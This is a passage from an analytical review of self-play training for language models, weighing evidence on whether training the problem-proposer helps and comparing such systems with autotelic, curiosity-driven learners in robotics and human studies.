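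*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* makes the stronger claim that a model's own data can improve it only if outside signals, such as a verifier's, shape the training loop. Without them, it argues, task-relevant information can only decrease. R-Zero's gains over its first three rounds are hard to reconcile with this, since its training used no outside check on the answers. Liu, Qi and colleagues' account allows for such gains as long as the model has unused knowledge.

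SOAR receives a very small outside signal. Each set's reward depends on how many of 256 answers were correct, so it carries at most about eight bits of information. Over 800 sets, the total is less than a kilobyte.

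## Testing whether training the proposer helps

A solver can improve by practising on problems from a proposer that never changes, so a better solver is not evidence that training the proposer was worth doing. The direct test is to run the same loop twice, with the same prompts, checks and gate, training the solver in both runs but the proposer in only one. The difference between the two solvers' final scores is the effect of training the proposer.

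### The same loop with an untrained proposer

When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver role of the general seven-billion-parameter model, its overall score rose from 39.8 to 45.4. When they trained both roles, it rose to 46.8. Training the solver alone therefore produced 5.6 of the 7 points gained. The other 1.4 points could be chance. Two of the nine benchmarks are AIME exams with 30 problems each, and the model attempts each problem once. One more correct AIME answer raises the overall score by 0.28 points, so five more would raise it by 1.4. Zhao and colleagues concede that training the proposer "may not be the most critical factor" and suspect that the two roles interfere with each other inside one model.

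The untrained proposer still changes during the run. It shares its weights with the solver, so training the solver changes it, and the examples in its prompt change as the buffer fills. The 1.4 points therefore measure only the effect of rewarding the proposer.

*CompassPlay* ran the same loop on the coder version of the model and compared it with a single run that trained only the solver. Rewarding the proposer for the solver's failure rate raised scores by 1.9 points in coding but lowered them by 0.3 in mathematics. Rewarding it for the cosine between gradients raised scores by 3.4 points in coding and 2.4 in mathematics, so the benefit of training the proposer may depend on the reward.

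R-Zero allows a cleaner test because its proposer and solver are separate copies. Huang and colleagues trained a solver on questions from a proposer that they left unchanged, and compared it with the full system:

| Starting model | Math, proposer untrained | Math, proposer trained | Difference | General reasoning, proposer untrained | General reasoning, proposer trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
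| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.01 | 49.93 | +4.92 | 28.52 | 31.15 | +2.63 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 52.10 | 53.72 | +1.62 | 31.29 | 34.50 | +3.21 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 27.51 | 29.32 | +1.81 | 10.04 | 11.12 | +1.08 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.98 | 38.52 | +1.54 | 21.30 | 23.00 | +1.70 |

The solver did better with a trained proposer in all eight comparisons. The largest difference is in math on the 4B model, and almost 60% of it comes from two of the seven benchmarks, AMC and Minerva. The other math differences are harder to tell apart from variation between runs. Huang and colleagues report one score per system without error bars, and the 4B system's math average is 49.93 in this comparison but 49.07 and 49.12 elsewhere in the paper.

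They also report that the trained proposer was already ahead after the first round, by 3.7 points on the 4B model and 1.5 points on the 8B model. If so, five proposer updates produced most of the benefit, and the proposer may have learned something fairly simple, such as avoiding easy or repetitive questions.

Other systems also benefit from training the proposer. When Jiang and colleagues stopped training OPT-Zero's proposer, the solver's accuracy on optimization problems fell, though it fell further when they stopped training the solver. *Skill Self-Play* (2026), which trains models to call software tools, reports a 2.1-point loss from freezing the proposer, much of it due to a 10-point fall in one component score.

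In *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026), trained and untrained proposers each wrote a set of search questions, and a fresh solver then trained on each set without self-play. Questions from the proposers trained by self-play produced better solvers, which rules out the explanation that a proposer and solver had merely adapted to each other. A model trained only to answer search questions wrote slightly less useful questions than the untrained model, so skill at solving was not enough to make a good proposer.

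### When a fixed proposer runs out of useful problems

Bailey and colleagues ran the longest of these comparisons, on the Lean theorems. With a frozen proposer, their system proved more theorems than reinforcement learning alone but fewer than the full system. The solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the frozen proposer wrote, so over time it could learn from fewer of them. Once there were none left to learn from, the solver was practising only on the original theorems, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

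The frozen proposer also did worse than a proposer trained without the judge, even though the trained one drifted into writing long statements joined by "or". But the frozen proposer did better than a trained proposer that had neither the judge nor an unsolved theorem in its prompt. In this system, a relevant prompt helped more than training. Bailey and colleagues point out that AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, also uses a fixed language model to write variants of the problem it is trying to solve.

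Training the proposer should therefore help more in long runs. Early on, an untrained proposer writes plenty of problems that the solver sometimes gets right, and a gate can pick them out. R-Zero's main results come after only 45 solver updates, when a fixed proposer may not yet have run out of such problems. But a long run also gives a trained proposer time to drift. R-Zero's 4B solver got worse in the fourth round, and Huang and colleagues don't report whether it would also have got worse with an untrained proposer.

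The benefit of training the proposer may also depend on the starting model. A stronger model might write good questions without training, which would explain why training added 4.9 points in math on the 4B Qwen model and only 1.6 on the 8B. But training added about as much on the 3B OctoThinker model as on the 8B.

### Adapting the problems without training the proposer

A fixed proposer can still supply problems that keep up with the solver if the system selects among them. Deng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, start from the usual training objective, in which the proposer maximizes its reward *r* minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from its starting point. The ideal trained proposer would write problem *x* with probability

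*q*(*x*) ∝ π₀(*x*) · e^(*r*(*x*)/β)

where π₀(*x*) is the probability that the untrained proposer writes it. Training would thus only change how often the proposer writes each problem, and selection can do that too.

In this system, a frozen model writes 2,000 problems and then a variation on each. The solver answers each variation several times to estimate its reward. A variation replaces the original problem if its reward is at least as high. Otherwise, it replaces the original with probability e^((new reward − old reward)/β). With β = 0.5, a variation that lowers the reward from 0.8 to 0.4 has a 45% chance of replacing the original. The method is approximate because it leaves out a correction for how likely the model is to write each variation.

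After three rounds, the solvers did about as well as R-Zero's on three models and took 52% to 61% less time to train. R-Zero used larger pools of questions on the two Qwen models, which exaggerates the time saved there, but training on OctoThinker-3B also took 57% less time. Solvers did worse when Deng and colleagues trained them on the frozen model's first questions without varying them. The results suggest that adapting the problems helps, but that training the proposer may be a slow way to do it.

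### Whether self-play reaches beyond the base model

Even if training the proposer helps, the solver may only be getting more reliable at problems it could already solve. Chae, Alam and Rastogi investigate this in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, using Absolute Zero's loop and the 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 coder models. They measure pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 5% to 60%, pass@1 rises by the same amount, but pass@128 barely changes because the untrained model would almost certainly succeed at least once in 128 attempts.

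On two coding benchmarks and AIME, the self-play models did better than the untrained models when given few attempts. They did worse when given many, but that difference was not statistically significant. Chae and colleagues conclude that self-play mostly raises the probability of solutions the model could already find, though it seems to preserve the model's range better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

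They also offer a proof that self-play can't go further. The solver learns only from its own attempts, so it never produces a solution that has zero probability and can't learn to produce it. But a language model gives almost every sequence of words some probability, so this version of the proof rules out very little. A second version covers solutions with very low probability and says their total probability can grow by at most a constant factor per update. If that factor were 1.05, 500 updates would allow growth by a factor of about 40 billion.

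Bailey and colleagues found that their full self-play system proved more theorems than repeated sampling from the untrained starting model did with the same number of generations. They trained for longer and steered the proposer toward unsolved theorems, so the limit that Chae and colleagues observed may not apply to every self-play system.

To see whether the proposer's problems got harder, Chae and colleagues took 800 deduction problems from different stages of training and had the trained and untrained 7B models attempt each one eight times. On later problems, solve rates were lower and answers were longer, and the trained model adjusted its answer length to the difficulty more than the untrained one did. They did not compare these problems with ones from an untrained proposer, so the changing examples in the prompt could have caused some of the increase in difficulty.

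The solver's entropy fell during training, but it fell less when Chae and colleagues froze the 3B model's proposer role. They suggest that training both roles puts twice as much pressure on the shared weights. New problems seemed to keep entropy up in Bailey and colleagues' system, which has separate weights for the proposer and solver. Sharing weights may therefore partly explain why training the proposer helped so little in Absolute Zero.

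Chae and colleagues also compared the weights before and after self-play. About 45.7% of the 7B model's weights had not changed, which is less than after ordinary reinforcement learning but more than after training on worked examples. It is unclear what this means for performance.

Aiming for easier problems with the tent-shaped reward lowered accuracy by 2%. Chae and colleagues nevertheless call the proposer "the critical component for improvement" in their conclusion. Their experiments don't establish this, because they report entropy but not accuracy for the run with a frozen proposer.

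### Other explanations for the gains

Some of the solver's improvement may depend little on the problems or even on correct marking. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, describes an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on the MATH-500 benchmark with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) replicated this contrast between Qwen and Llama. It also found that the Qwen model improved when rewarded for matching a wrong majority answer. R-Zero gives this same reward whenever the solver's majority vote is wrong, so part of its gain on Qwen models may not depend on correct labels.

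There are several explanations for why random rewards work. The effects of random rewards should cancel out on average, but training methods usually "clip" updates, which limits how much the probability of a token can change at once. Clipping may leave a small bias toward what the model already does, such as code-style reasoning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates with random rewards mainly lower entropy. According to *Checking the Checkers*, other work finds the clipping bias too small to explain the gains, attributes them to the strength of the model, and reports gains on some models outside the Qwen family.

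*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) also suggests that the gains depend partly on what a model has already learned. Two versions of OLMo-2 from different points in its initial training improved by different amounts, even though they learned from the same stored answers with the same random rewards.

Contamination is another possibility. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only training with correct rewards gave stable gains. R-Zero's 4B model gained 11.4 points on MATH-500 but lost 0.7 points on the newer AIME 2025 exam. AIME is also much harder, so contamination is only one possible reason for the difference.

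A model that learns the expected answer format can also appear to reason better. This may explain OctoThinker-8B's gain of about 20 points on MMLU-Pro, which was slightly larger with an untrained proposer than with a trained one. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that Qwen base models scored much lower when researchers put questions in the official chat format, so a benchmark gain can depend heavily on how questions are formatted when the model is tested before training.

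Self-play also uses extra compute, and in Sundaram and colleagues' experiment on hard MATH problems, extra attempts alone gave about 30% of the improvement that SOAR's questions did. In a fair comparison, the run with the untrained proposer would also get the compute that the other run uses to train its proposer.

Latent ability, contamination and format learning should affect the solver whether or not the proposer is trained, so they can explain much of the total gain without explaining the difference between the two runs. The Llama-derived OctoThinker models provide a partial test. With an untrained proposer, the two Qwen models gained 2.4 and 3.5 points in math, while the OctoThinker models gained only 0.9 and 0.6. Training the proposer added another 1.8 and 1.5 points on the OctoThinker models, about as much as on the larger Qwen model. The gain that shrinks outside the Qwen family is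 therefore the one that doesn't need a trained proposer, as one would expect if it came from abilities Qwen already had. However, the differences are small, and OctoThinker's developers had trained the models further from Llama, so they aren't a pure test of the Llama family.

Absolute Zero also gained less on Llama, but so did training on human-written problems. Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.8 points less than the general 7B Qwen model from self-play and 2.0 points less from human-written problems.

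### Self-made and human-made problems

Huang and colleagues' comparison with human-made math problems gives these averages for the 4B Qwen model over the seven math and three general reasoning benchmarks:

| Training problems | Math | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| From an untrained proposer | 45.0 | 28.5 |
| From R-Zero's trained proposer | 49.9 | 31.2 |
| Human-made | 50.6 | 32.1 |
| R-Zero's and human-made, mixed | 51.0 | 33.1 |

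On this model, training the proposer closes most of the gap to human-made problems. In math, human-made problems still lead by 0.6 points, but the size of that lead depends on one small exam, AIME 2024, on which R-Zero's problems produced a score 3.1 points higher. Without that exam, the lead is 1.2 points.

The mixture has the highest averages, so adding R-Zero's problems to the human ones seems to help. Training on R-Zero's problems first and human problems afterwards worked better still, scoring 2.35 points above human problems alone. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model first acquires reasoning ability and then makes better use of reliable answers. But the two-stage model was also trained for longer, and they don't report results for a model trained equally long on human problems alone.

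### A more convincing test

A convincing test would need at least an untrained proposer that really stays fixed, equal compute for both runs, several repetitions with different random seeds, models from more than one family, and a run long enough for the fixed proposer's problems to become too easy. No published comparison described here meets all five requirements:

| Comparison | Untrained proposer | Model families | Repetitions | Compute | Length |
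|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Changes with the solver | One | One score per version | Not matched | 500 steps |
| *CompassPlay*, coding | Changes with the solver | One | One solver-only run, three for each reward | GPU-hours reported for trained proposers | 200 steps |
| Huang and colleagues | Fixed | Two | One score per version | Not matched | 45 solver updates |
| Bailey and colleagues | Fixed | One | One run per version | Compared by number of generations | Millions of generations |

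Bailey and colleagues come closest on length and compute, and Huang and colleagues come closest on model families. The number of repetitions matters because most of the measured benefits are small. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, roughly as they did with the failure-rate reward in *CompassPlay*, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.5 points requires about eight runs of each version. A five-point difference, like the one on R-Zero's 4B model, would require only two or three.

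Two further versions would make the result easier to interpret. In one, the solver would train on the same problems with random rewards, to measure how much it improves without any information about its answers. The other would keep the proposer fixed but select and vary its problems as Deng and colleagues do. If this second version matched the trained proposer over a long run with equal compute, there would be little reason to train the proposer.

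## What makes a learner autotelic, and which earlier systems came close

A proposer that clearly helps its solver may still have nothing like an interest in the problems it writes. The word *autotelic*, for activities that people pursue for their own sake, comes from the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi. In the 1970s he studied painters, rock climbers, surgeons and others who worked hard at difficult activities, often without expecting money or status.

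### Challenge matched to skill

The roboticist Steels (2004) summarises this work in *The Architecture of Flow*. An activity is autotelic if the motivation comes from the person rather than from rewards and punishments given by others. Such activities often produce *flow*, a state of deep concentration in which people lose track of time and stop worrying about rewards.

Csikszentmihalyi explained flow as a balance between challenge and skill. A climber feels anxious on a wall far beyond her ability and bored on one far below it. As practice raises her skill, she needs harder routes to keep the balance.

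A learnability reward resembles Csikszentmihalyi's account because it is also highest when a problem is neither too easy nor too hard. But Csikszentmihalyi also requires that the challenge mean something to the person and that she control its level herself. A school could give every pupil exercises of exactly the right difficulty and still meet neither condition.

Steels turned the idea into a design for robots, which he called the autotelic principle. The agent estimates its own skill and the challenge of each situation, and compares both with its long-run averages. It can adjust the challenge, for example by analysing every object in a scene or only the rough outlines. It chooses actions by considering both how well the challenge matches its skill and how useful the action is for its other goals, so it may prefer a less useful action whose challenge better matches its skill. In his experiments,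 Steels found that agents had to disturb their challenge levels occasionally, or they could settle into a balance that kept them from becoming more skilled.

However, as with the coin toss, a challenge can match the agent's skill without teaching it anything.

### Learning progress on a play mat

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, cite flow as an influence but reward learning progress instead. Their robot predicts what its sensors will register after each action and records the size of its error. It divides its experiences into regions, each with its own predictor and list of errors, and calculates for each region

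progress = (average error 15 steps ago) − (average error now)

Each average covers about 25 errors. Like other agents rewarded for progress, the robot would stop seeking out noise, such as an unpredictable bounce off a wall.

Averaging errors separately in each region keeps the robot from being rewarded just for changing activities. Suppose its error is 0.5 when it grips objects and 0.1 when it tracks a light. If it kept a single average for all activities, switching from gripping to tracking would lower that average by up to 0.4, and the robot would get a large reward without having learned anything.

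Oudeyer and colleagues put a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's play mat with one toy to bite and another to bash. It could turn its head, bash with a leg and crouch to bite. Three yes-or-no sensors detected an object in view, something in its mouth and something swinging in front of it. Nobody programmed it to use the toys. In one run, it started with random actions and then mostly looked around. Next it bit and bashed regardless of where the toys were. Later it concentrated on biting the first toy, and finally on bashing the second.

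The researchers also ran 200 simulations based on data from the robot. All of them had a period of frequent successful biting, and 78% also had a period of frequent successful bashing. Only 34% followed the full order, in which looking around came first and misdirected bites and bashes came before successful ones, so the order is just a tendency.

However, the robot chose actions to improve its predictions rather than to achieve goals it had set itself.

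### Goals of one's own

*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) uses "autotelic" only for agents that have goals. It defines a goal as a pair (*z*, *R*), where *z* is a compact representation of the goal and *R* is a function that measures whether the agent has achieved it. For example, *z* could be the sentence "grow any blue object", and *R* could return 1 once a blue object has grown.

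An agent that is intrinsically motivated to set and master its own goals has four things to learn: how to represent goals, which goals are valid, which one to choose next, and how to tell whether it has reached one. In practice, Colas and colleagues call an agent autotelic even if it only chooses its goals and its designers supply the rest. They regard agents that learn more of the four as more advanced.

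Whether an agent counts as autotelic can also depend on what is considered part of the agent. At the start of each training episode, the game-playing program Agent57 selects how much weight to give the game's reward and how much to give a bonus for exploring. Its developers presented this as a way to adjust rewards and didn't mention goals. Colas and colleagues argue that if the selection mechanism counts as part of the agent, each weighting is a goal and Agent57 is autotelic.

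A single label therefore covers very different systems. Five separate questions show the differences more clearly:

1. Who generates the goals? An agent may pick from its designers' list, recombine parts of goals it already knows, or invent new kinds of goal.
2. Who defines success? The designers may supply the test, or the agent may learn or write its own.
3. What drives the choice of goals? An autotelic agent chooses them for the sake of the activity or of learning.
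4. Does this drive track learning progress or only difficulty? In the earlier example, the solver got the counting and squaring problems right equally often, but practice helped only with counting.
5. Does the interest shape what the agent does beyond training? Climbers look for new routes without a training schedule, and Steels's agent would sacrifice some usefulness for a better challenge.

On the third question, an artificial agent can count as intrinsically motivated even though designers wrote its reward formula. Oudeyer and colleagues argue that the component that calculates the reward can be part of the agent. People didn't design their own curiosity either. Colas and colleagues attribute it to evolution, which favoured reproductive success and not any particular future skill. It therefore makes more sense to ask what the reward depends on than who wrote it. For example, a reward for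 a fall in the agent's own errors depends on its learning, unlike a reward for points in a game. Csikszentmihalyi's account also involves enjoyment, which none of the five questions can detect.

### How people choose what to learn

Experiments on human interest help show whether a learner has to track progress. In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed 7- and 8-month-old infants sequences of events and measured when they looked away. They used a model of an ideal learner to estimate each event's probability *P*, and defined the event's complexity as −log *P*. An event with a probability of 90% has a complexity of 0.15 bits, one with 50% has 1 bit, and one with 1% has 6.6 bits.

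The infants were most likely to look away when complexity was very low or very high. Burda and colleagues used the same quantity as a curiosity reward, but their reward keeps rising as events become more surprising, whereas the infants' attention fell when events were very surprising. A preference for moderately surprising events or a preference for learning progress could produce the infants' behavior, so the result doesn't show which one guides them.

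Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, separated the two more directly. They had 382 adults play an online game with four families of monsters. On each turn, a player chose a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked and learned whether the guess was right. After 15 compulsory turns with each family, players had 250 turns to divide as they wished. The researchers told 196 of them to learn as much as possible for a test and gave the other 186 no learning goal. This is how the two groups divided their turns:

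| What determined the food | Told to learn | Free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, the only one that varied | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| One feature, with a second irrelevant one | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| A combination of two features | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Chance | 36.9% | 23.4% |

The people told to learn spent the most time on the one family where there was nothing to learn. They may have thought their low scores meant they needed more practice. Players who guess at random between two foods are right half the time, so a proposer reward that peaks at a 50% solve rate would also be highest for this activity.

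Ten and colleagues then fitted models to the players' choices. Players used their success rate to avoid easy activities, but the models that fitted best also included learning progress. Ten and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to progress steers people away from unlearnable tasks. How players divided their time suggests that the influence of progress is limited, at least when people expect a test.

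Many players challenged themselves without being asked. In the group with no learning goal, 52 people (28%) mastered all three learnable families, compared with 88 (45%) in the group that had one. (The paper's text gives 30% and 37%, but those figures match the shares who mastered exactly two families, with the groups swapped.) Players who chose intermediate levels of challenge tended to learn the most.

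Young children also seem to use learning progress to decide what to explore. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), 102 four-year-olds guessed where characters were hiding in a touchscreen game. The children could switch characters whenever they liked, and they preferred ones that were newer and offered more progress. Those with a stronger interest in progress also learned better. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues), people were more likely to stay with an activity while they were making more progress, and they chose the next one partly by how much progress they expected.

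Human interest therefore seems to depend on progress, novelty and success rate. An artificial learner would not need to choose by progress alone to resemble it, but if it ignored progress, it would lack something these experiments found in both children and adults.

### Machines that invent questions

Jürgen Schmidhuber designed some of the earliest candidates. As Oudeyer and colleagues describe it, one of his agents moved around a simulated grid and compared its prediction error for a situation before and after experiencing it once. It learned faster than it otherwise would have, even when parts of the grid were pure noise. But a comparison based on a single experience depends heavily on chance.

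In 1997, Schmidhuber described agents that make up their own questions. Two modules jointly write a small program that serves as an experiment, and each predicts the result. If they disagree, the module that was wrong gives up reward to the one that was right, so each gains from experiments whose results it can predict and the other can't. Neither gains once both can predict the result, and neither gains on average from predicting a coin toss. However, the reward depends on a difference in knowledge between the modules and doesn't measure how much either has learned.

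Schmidhuber's PowerPlay (2011) requires a measured improvement. It searches for a new task together with a change to the solver, trying simpler combinations first. It accepts the pair only if the old solver fails the task and the changed solver succeeds at both the new task and every task accepted before. Every accepted task is evidence of progress, but the progress may be trivial. Memorising the answer to 17 + 25 would count if the old solver got it wrong. Checking for lost skills also takes more computation as the list of tasks grows.

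### Two roles in one environment

In asymmetric self-play (2017), Sukhbaatar and colleagues give one agent two roles, called Alice and Bob. Alice performs some actions in an environment such as a maze. Bob then has to undo them or, if the environment resets, repeat what Alice achieved. If Alice takes *t*ₐ steps and Bob takes *t*ᵦ, the rewards are proportional to

Alice: max(0, *t*ᵦ − *t*ₐ)

Bob: −*t*ᵦ

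If Alice opens a door in five steps and Bob needs twelve to close it and return to the start, Alice's reward is 7 and Bob's is −12. Alice's steps reduce its reward, so it earns the most from tasks that are quick for Alice and slow for Bob. Alice also carries out each task before Bob tries, which rules out most impossible tasks.

Colas and colleagues list this method among those that aim for goals that are neither too easy nor impossible. But Alice's reward measures difficulty, and when Bob fails, he is treated as having used all the remaining time. A task that Bob never learns would therefore keep earning Alice a high reward.

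### Conjectures and programming puzzles

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) introduced Minimo, the theorem-proving system that starts from axioms alone. The paper compares mathematics to a board game whose rules a computer can check. Unlike the rules of a board game, which define winning, the axioms don't determine which theorems are worth proving, so the paper bases the reward on intrinsic motivation.

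Minimo uses one language model both to write conjectures and to guide the search for their proofs. When the search finds a proof, the system measures the conjecture's difficulty by how low a probability the model assigned to that proof. It then trains the model to write more conjectures that are hard but provable. Minimo generates its own goals, but a proof checker defines success, and the system chooses conjectures by their difficulty rather than by what the model learns from proving them.

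The creators of two systems that write programming puzzles call these systems autotelic. Each puzzle is a Python function that returns True for a correct answer. For example, a puzzle might accept any seven-letter palindrome. The system that writes the puzzle therefore also writes the test for success, and Python only runs it. This brings the system closer to Colas and colleagues' full definition of a goal.

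In CodePlay (2023), Teodorescu and colleagues train a language model to write puzzles for a solver, rewarding it for puzzles that are novel and suitably difficult. ACES (2024), by Pourcel and colleagues, prompts a model to write puzzles without training it. ACES labels each puzzle with the skills it requires, such as recursion or handling text, and groups puzzles that require the same combination. To get a new puzzle, it picks a target combination and prompts the model with related puzzles. Among puzzles that require the same skills, it favours those that a solver often fails. Both systems select for variety and difficulty, but neither measures whether a puzzle improves the solver.

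### A language model that predicts its own progress

In *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025), a language-model agent chooses its goals based on learning progress. The agent is a 248-million-parameter model trained in Little-Zoo, a text-based world where it can pick up objects, grow plants and feed animals. A goal consists of an instruction and a starting scene. "Grow lion" is impossible if the scene contains no water, because the agent needs water to grow plants. Of the 25,000 goals in the main experiment, about 20,000 were impossible and only about 25 involved growing carnivores.

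Testing the agent on every goal at regular intervals would reveal its progress but take far too many attempts. A second version of the language model therefore reads each goal and estimates the agent's chance of success, *C*. It learns from the agent's recent successes and failures, and the system keeps older versions of it for comparison:

estimated progress = |*C* now − *C* earlier|

A goal whose estimated chance of success rises from 0.30 to 0.45 scores 0.15, the absolute change. An impossible goal that stays at 0 and a mastered one that stays at 0.98 both score zero. If the agent begins to forget a skill and the estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the goal scores 0.2 and the agent practices it again. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi recommend using absolute values in models of human curiosity too (*Why learning progress needs absolute values*, 2024).

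The agent chooses a share of its goals at random, falling from 100% to 20% during training, and selects the rest in proportion to this score. Future improvement is what matters, but the score measures past change, so a goal that is about to become learnable scores zero until the estimates start to change.

Because the estimator processes goals as language, results on one goal also change its estimates for similar ones. On four kinds of achievable goal that the agent had never practised, the estimates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately and assumed new goals had zero chance of success.

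Over eight runs of 500,000 attempts, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groupings to reach a 90% success rate in every category. A version given the categories, with all the impossible goals in one group, learned faster because it could rule those goals out together. When no goal showed any progress, MAGELLAN could find a new one only by choosing at random, and four out of five random choices landed on an impossible goal.

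### Inventing goals and tracking progress

| System | Source of goals | Test of success | What makes a goal attractive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play-mat robot | None, only actions | None | Falling prediction error |
| Question-inventing agents | Invented experiments | Running the program | Disagreement between modules |
| PowerPlay | Invented tasks | A test that comes with each task | A new success without losing old ones |
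| Asymmetric self-play | Alice's actions | Matching Alice's start or end state | Extra time Bob needs |
| Minimo | Invented conjectures | Proof checker | Hard but provable |
| CodePlay | Invented puzzles | A test in each puzzle | Suitable difficulty and novelty |
| ACES | Invented puzzles | A test in each puzzle | Variety and difficulty |
| MAGELLAN | The designers' set | The environment | Change in estimated success |

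Most of the systems that invent goals choose them by difficulty or novelty, while MAGELLAN tracks progress but doesn't invent goals. PowerPlay invents goals and measures progress, but it has been demonstrated only on small problems.

Whether an interest lasts beyond training is harder to judge. The question hardly applies to the play-mat robot and PowerPlay, because all they do is learn. MAGELLAN's agent has separate tests, but Gaven and colleagues choose the goals for them, and the agent's estimates of its own progress don't affect what it does during them.

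## Is such a proposer the closest analogue yet to an interest-driven learner?

The five questions that distinguish the earlier systems also apply to proposers. The table compares Absolute Zero, R-Zero and SOAR with Minimo, which invents conjectures, and MAGELLAN, which chooses goals by estimated progress.

| Question | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | SOAR | Minimo | MAGELLAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it generate its own goals? | Yes: it writes Python programs, within three task types | Yes: it writes questions in ordinary language, within mathematics | Yes: it writes questions without seeing the target problems | Yes: it writes conjectures from given axioms | No: it picks from 25,000 goals that its designers supplied |
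| Does it define success? | Partly: its program fixes the answer, and Python computes it | No: the solver's majority vote supplies the answer | Partly: it writes an answer to each question, often a wrong one | Partly: its conjecture says what to prove, and a proof checker judges the proof | No: the environment decides |
| Does it choose goals for the sake of the activity or of learning? | Partly: its reward depends on its own success rate | Weakly: its reward depends on another model's uncertainty | No: its reward depends on scores on the researchers' problems | Partly: it favours conjectures that are hard but provable | Yes: it favours goals on which its own estimated success is changing |
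| Does it track progress? | No: it uses the failure rate before practice | No: it uses the agreement rate before practice | Yes: it compares the solver before and after practice | No: it uses the difficulty of the proof | Yes: it compares newer and older estimates of success |
| Does the interest last beyond training? | Unknown: the reported tests cover only solving | Weak evidence: the frozen proposer still writes useful questions when prompted | Some evidence: the trained proposer still writes useful questions when prompted | Unknown: its conjectures come from the training loop | Unknown: researchers choose the goals in its tests |

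Absolute Zero's entries are almost the same as those of Minimo, which came a year earlier. Absolute Zero mainly adds range, because Python programs cover far more kinds of task than statements built from a few axioms. R-Zero extends this range to ordinary language. SOAR tracks progress, as MAGELLAN does, but much more coarsely. When *CompassPlay* rebuilt SOAR, the 256 questions in each step received only two to four different reward values.

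### What researchers say about the likeness

Several papers use the language of human motivation to describe systems that write tasks. In the robot system of *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026), a language model looks at a scene, consults a record of its earlier attempts and suggests tasks. The system favours tasks that are new and neither too easy nor too hard. The paper calls this preference intrinsic curiosity and the activity play, by analogy with young children. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, repeats the claim that Absolute Zero generates tasks that maximize its own learning progress, but the system's reward formula does not measure learning progress.

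Sundaram and colleagues also associate learnability rewards with curiosity, but as a criticism. They argue that self-play must "go beyond pure curiosity by grounding the process in actual performance", and their method, SOAR, rewards measured improvement. Oudeyer and colleagues' older work rewarded a curious robot for measured improvement too, so in that respect SOAR is closer to their idea of curiosity than the learnability rewards it was meant to replace.

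Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) come closest to denying this in *Is this machine playing?*. They studied agents with no assigned task or reward, and contrast them with systems in which an engineered signal, such as learnability or learning progress, defines what counts as development. They don't claim that systems with such a signal can't have interests.

These remarks mostly describe the systems without arguing for or against the likeness. The arguments have to come from how the systems work.

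### The case for

A proposer learns to write goals, whereas MAGELLAN can practise only the goals on its list. By Colas and colleagues' standard, Absolute Zero's proposer is fairly advanced, because it learns two parts of goal-setting that designers often supply. Through the penalty for invalid programs, it learns which goals are valid, and through the learnability reward, it learns which ones to choose.

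The problems it writes also change with the solver's ability. A problem stops earning reward once the solver always gets it right, so over many updates the proposer shifts to harder ones, much as a climber who has mastered a route gets bored and looks for a harder one.

Absolute Zero also resembles an interest-driven learner in that the same weights set the tasks and attempt them. Practice at solving one kind of program can change the programs the model writes, much as a person's interests and skills often develop together.

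However, the two roles are less unified than the shared weights suggest. Zhao and colleagues define the overall objective as the proposer's reward plus λ times the solver's reward, where λ sets the balance between them. With 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a problem that the solver sometimes gets right contributes

(1 − *s*) + λ*s*

If λ is 1, the total is 1 at any solve rate above zero, including when the solver always succeeds and all of the reward is the solver's. An agent that maximized this total would avoid problems it never solved but would have no reason to prefer a challenge to a trivial problem. The preference for difficulty arises because the training program credits each role only for its own reward. This follows from the formula and isn't a result that Zhao and colleagues report. A climber may also want both a hard route and a successful climb, but she weighs the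 two herself.

### Whose choices are they?

People chose each system's subject, wrote its prompts and set its reward formula. That alone doesn't rule out a proposer being like an interest-driven learner, because nobody chooses the genes, family or school that shaped their own interests.

A bigger difference is that a person's interest can lead to other subjects. A child who loves dinosaurs may end up studying geology or drawing animals. R-Zero always prompts its proposer for a mathematics problem, and Absolute Zero prompts for one of three kinds of task, even if the solver has little left to learn from them.

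The prompts also make it hard to tell which preferences the model has acquired. Both systems' prompts ask for hard problems, so a model can write them just by following instructions. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers would have to give trained and untrained proposers the same prompt and compare the problems they write.

### Difficulty without progress

Two problems can earn the same reward even when only one teaches the solver anything, as the counting and squaring problems showed. *CompassPlay* makes the same objection to rewards based on the solve rate.

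However, people also use their success rate as a cue, and this may have led some players in Ten and colleagues' monster game toward the family they couldn't learn to predict.

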